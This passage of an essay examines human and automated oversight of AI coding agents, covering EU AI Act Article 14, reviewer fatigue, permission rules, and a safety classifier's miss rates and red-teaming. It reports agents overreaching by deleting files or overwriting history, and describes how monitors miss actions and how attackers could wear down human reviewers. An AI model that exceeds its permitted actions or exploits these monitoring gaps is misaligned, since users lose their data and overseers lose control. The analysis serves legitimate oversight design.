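Even attentive reviewers can miss harmful actions, because some requests give them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code.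 *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can also be harmless by itself but harmful as the last step of a sequence.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and migration. An ordinary coding agent is probably not among them.

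The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system with a button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this check where it is disproportionate under the law.

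Article 14 doesn't limit how many decisions one person may have to check, or for how long, and it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Its weakest part is its reliance on people being aware of their own bias. Mackworth's participants did no better when he warned them to be especially alert. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavier users may hear of more problems and also approve more, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This evidence is only indirect, because knowing about problems with agents is different from knowing about one's own bias.

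*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism, arguing that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still have 400 cases to clear in a shift, which leaves little time to check each one.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, but amendments adopted in June 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that fall under EU product laws, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the new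 dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

For AI in machinery, including robots, the amendments direct the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The plug-inserting arm would therefore probably fall under those rules, which the Commission has yet to write, and not directly under Article 14.

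### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to ask people to make fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual requests. They evidently engage more with plans, though they may reject many because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger. A person who approves a plan also doesn't see the commands that will carry it out.

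Standing rules also reduce the number of decisions, but people often write them too broadly. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allow practically any command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting things, with 113 people who supervised a simulated agent. According to Salerno and colleagues, these rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

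A more radical remedy is to have a program check every action. Anthropic's version, Claude Code's auto mode, is now the default on several plans. A classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

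This classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6 per cent. A second check helps little if it mostly catches what the first one already catches.

In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who had asked the agent to "clean up" some work had not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. The user could settle such a question in seconds, so these are good cases to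 send to a person.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A person needs five seconds to approve a routine request and a minute to examine a blocked or audited action properly. The table uses the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent and the classifier's error rates from the earlier test. It assumes the person never overturns a correct block.

| Arrangement | Human time per day | Dangerous actions stopped |
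|---|---|---|
| One person approves everything | 14 hours | 1.4 of 10 |
| Two people approve everything separately | 28 hours | 2.5 of 10 |
| Classifier blocks, person examines the blocks | 48 minutes | 8.3 of 10 |
| The same, plus a random audit of 100 allowed actions | 2.5 hours | 8.3 of 10 |

Besides saving time, the classifier makes the reviewer less likely to stop expecting trouble, because about one in six of the actions she reviews is now dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. The second row assumes that the two people's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic if both are bored by the same screen. On that assumption, two careful reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of errors would together miss only 4 per cent, so a second person helps most when the first is already good.

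The random audit takes place after the agent has acted, so it cannot stop an action. It has only about a 2 per cent chance of finding one of the day's missed actions, but over months it can show whether the classifier is getting worse. It also requires a record of what the agent did, and only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study logged or audited their agents' actions. Auditors can find more missed actions by concentrating on those that are hard to undo, although they then learn less about the agent's other actions.

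Shorter shifts would probably help human reviewers, but not enough. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so a fresh reviewer every half-hour would still miss most of them. A supervisor can also plant harmless test cases. Adding twenty a day among 1,000 requests would take the reviewer less than two minutes, at five seconds each, and would make the events she is looking for much less rare. The supervisor could also measure how many she catches, which approval rates don't show. Most of the effort would go into inventing convincing cases. If they all resemble last month's attacks, she will get better at recognising only attacks of that kind.

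Automated monitors have the same weakness. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks, including ones Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12 to 7 per cent. But someone has to keep looking for new gaps, as the Road Runner case showed. Attackers may also target the human reviewer. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that could wear people down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

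### A safeguard or a formality?

There is a good case for keeping a person in the loop. In the Atari experiment, people prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders using only their own judgement of what was unacceptable. This worked because the games were slow, the danger was obvious and a single action was enough to avert it. In Tempe, an attentive driver would probably have had time to prevent the crash. A person may also object to something that no classifier has learned to recognise, which matters most for new failures. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

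Critics reply that people seldom oversee AI under such favourable conditions. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," one critic says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, adding that it brings new problems. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that there is no evidence that human oversight works. That claim is too strong given the Atari results, but the evidence from coding agents suggests that having people approve every action works badly.

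A nominal overseer can also be blamed for other people's decisions. If a company gives one person 10,000 actions a day to approve, its records will show that she approved the one that erased the customer database, but not that she had five seconds to look at it. The operator in Tempe was at fault for watching television, but Uber had designed a job in which one person's inattention could be fatal.

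An overseer is an effective safeguard only if she has enough time and information to judge each case, and the authority to stop the system. Her employer can test this by planting cases with known problems in her work under normal conditions. If she catches one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the employer needs to redesign the job before relying on her to prevent accidents.
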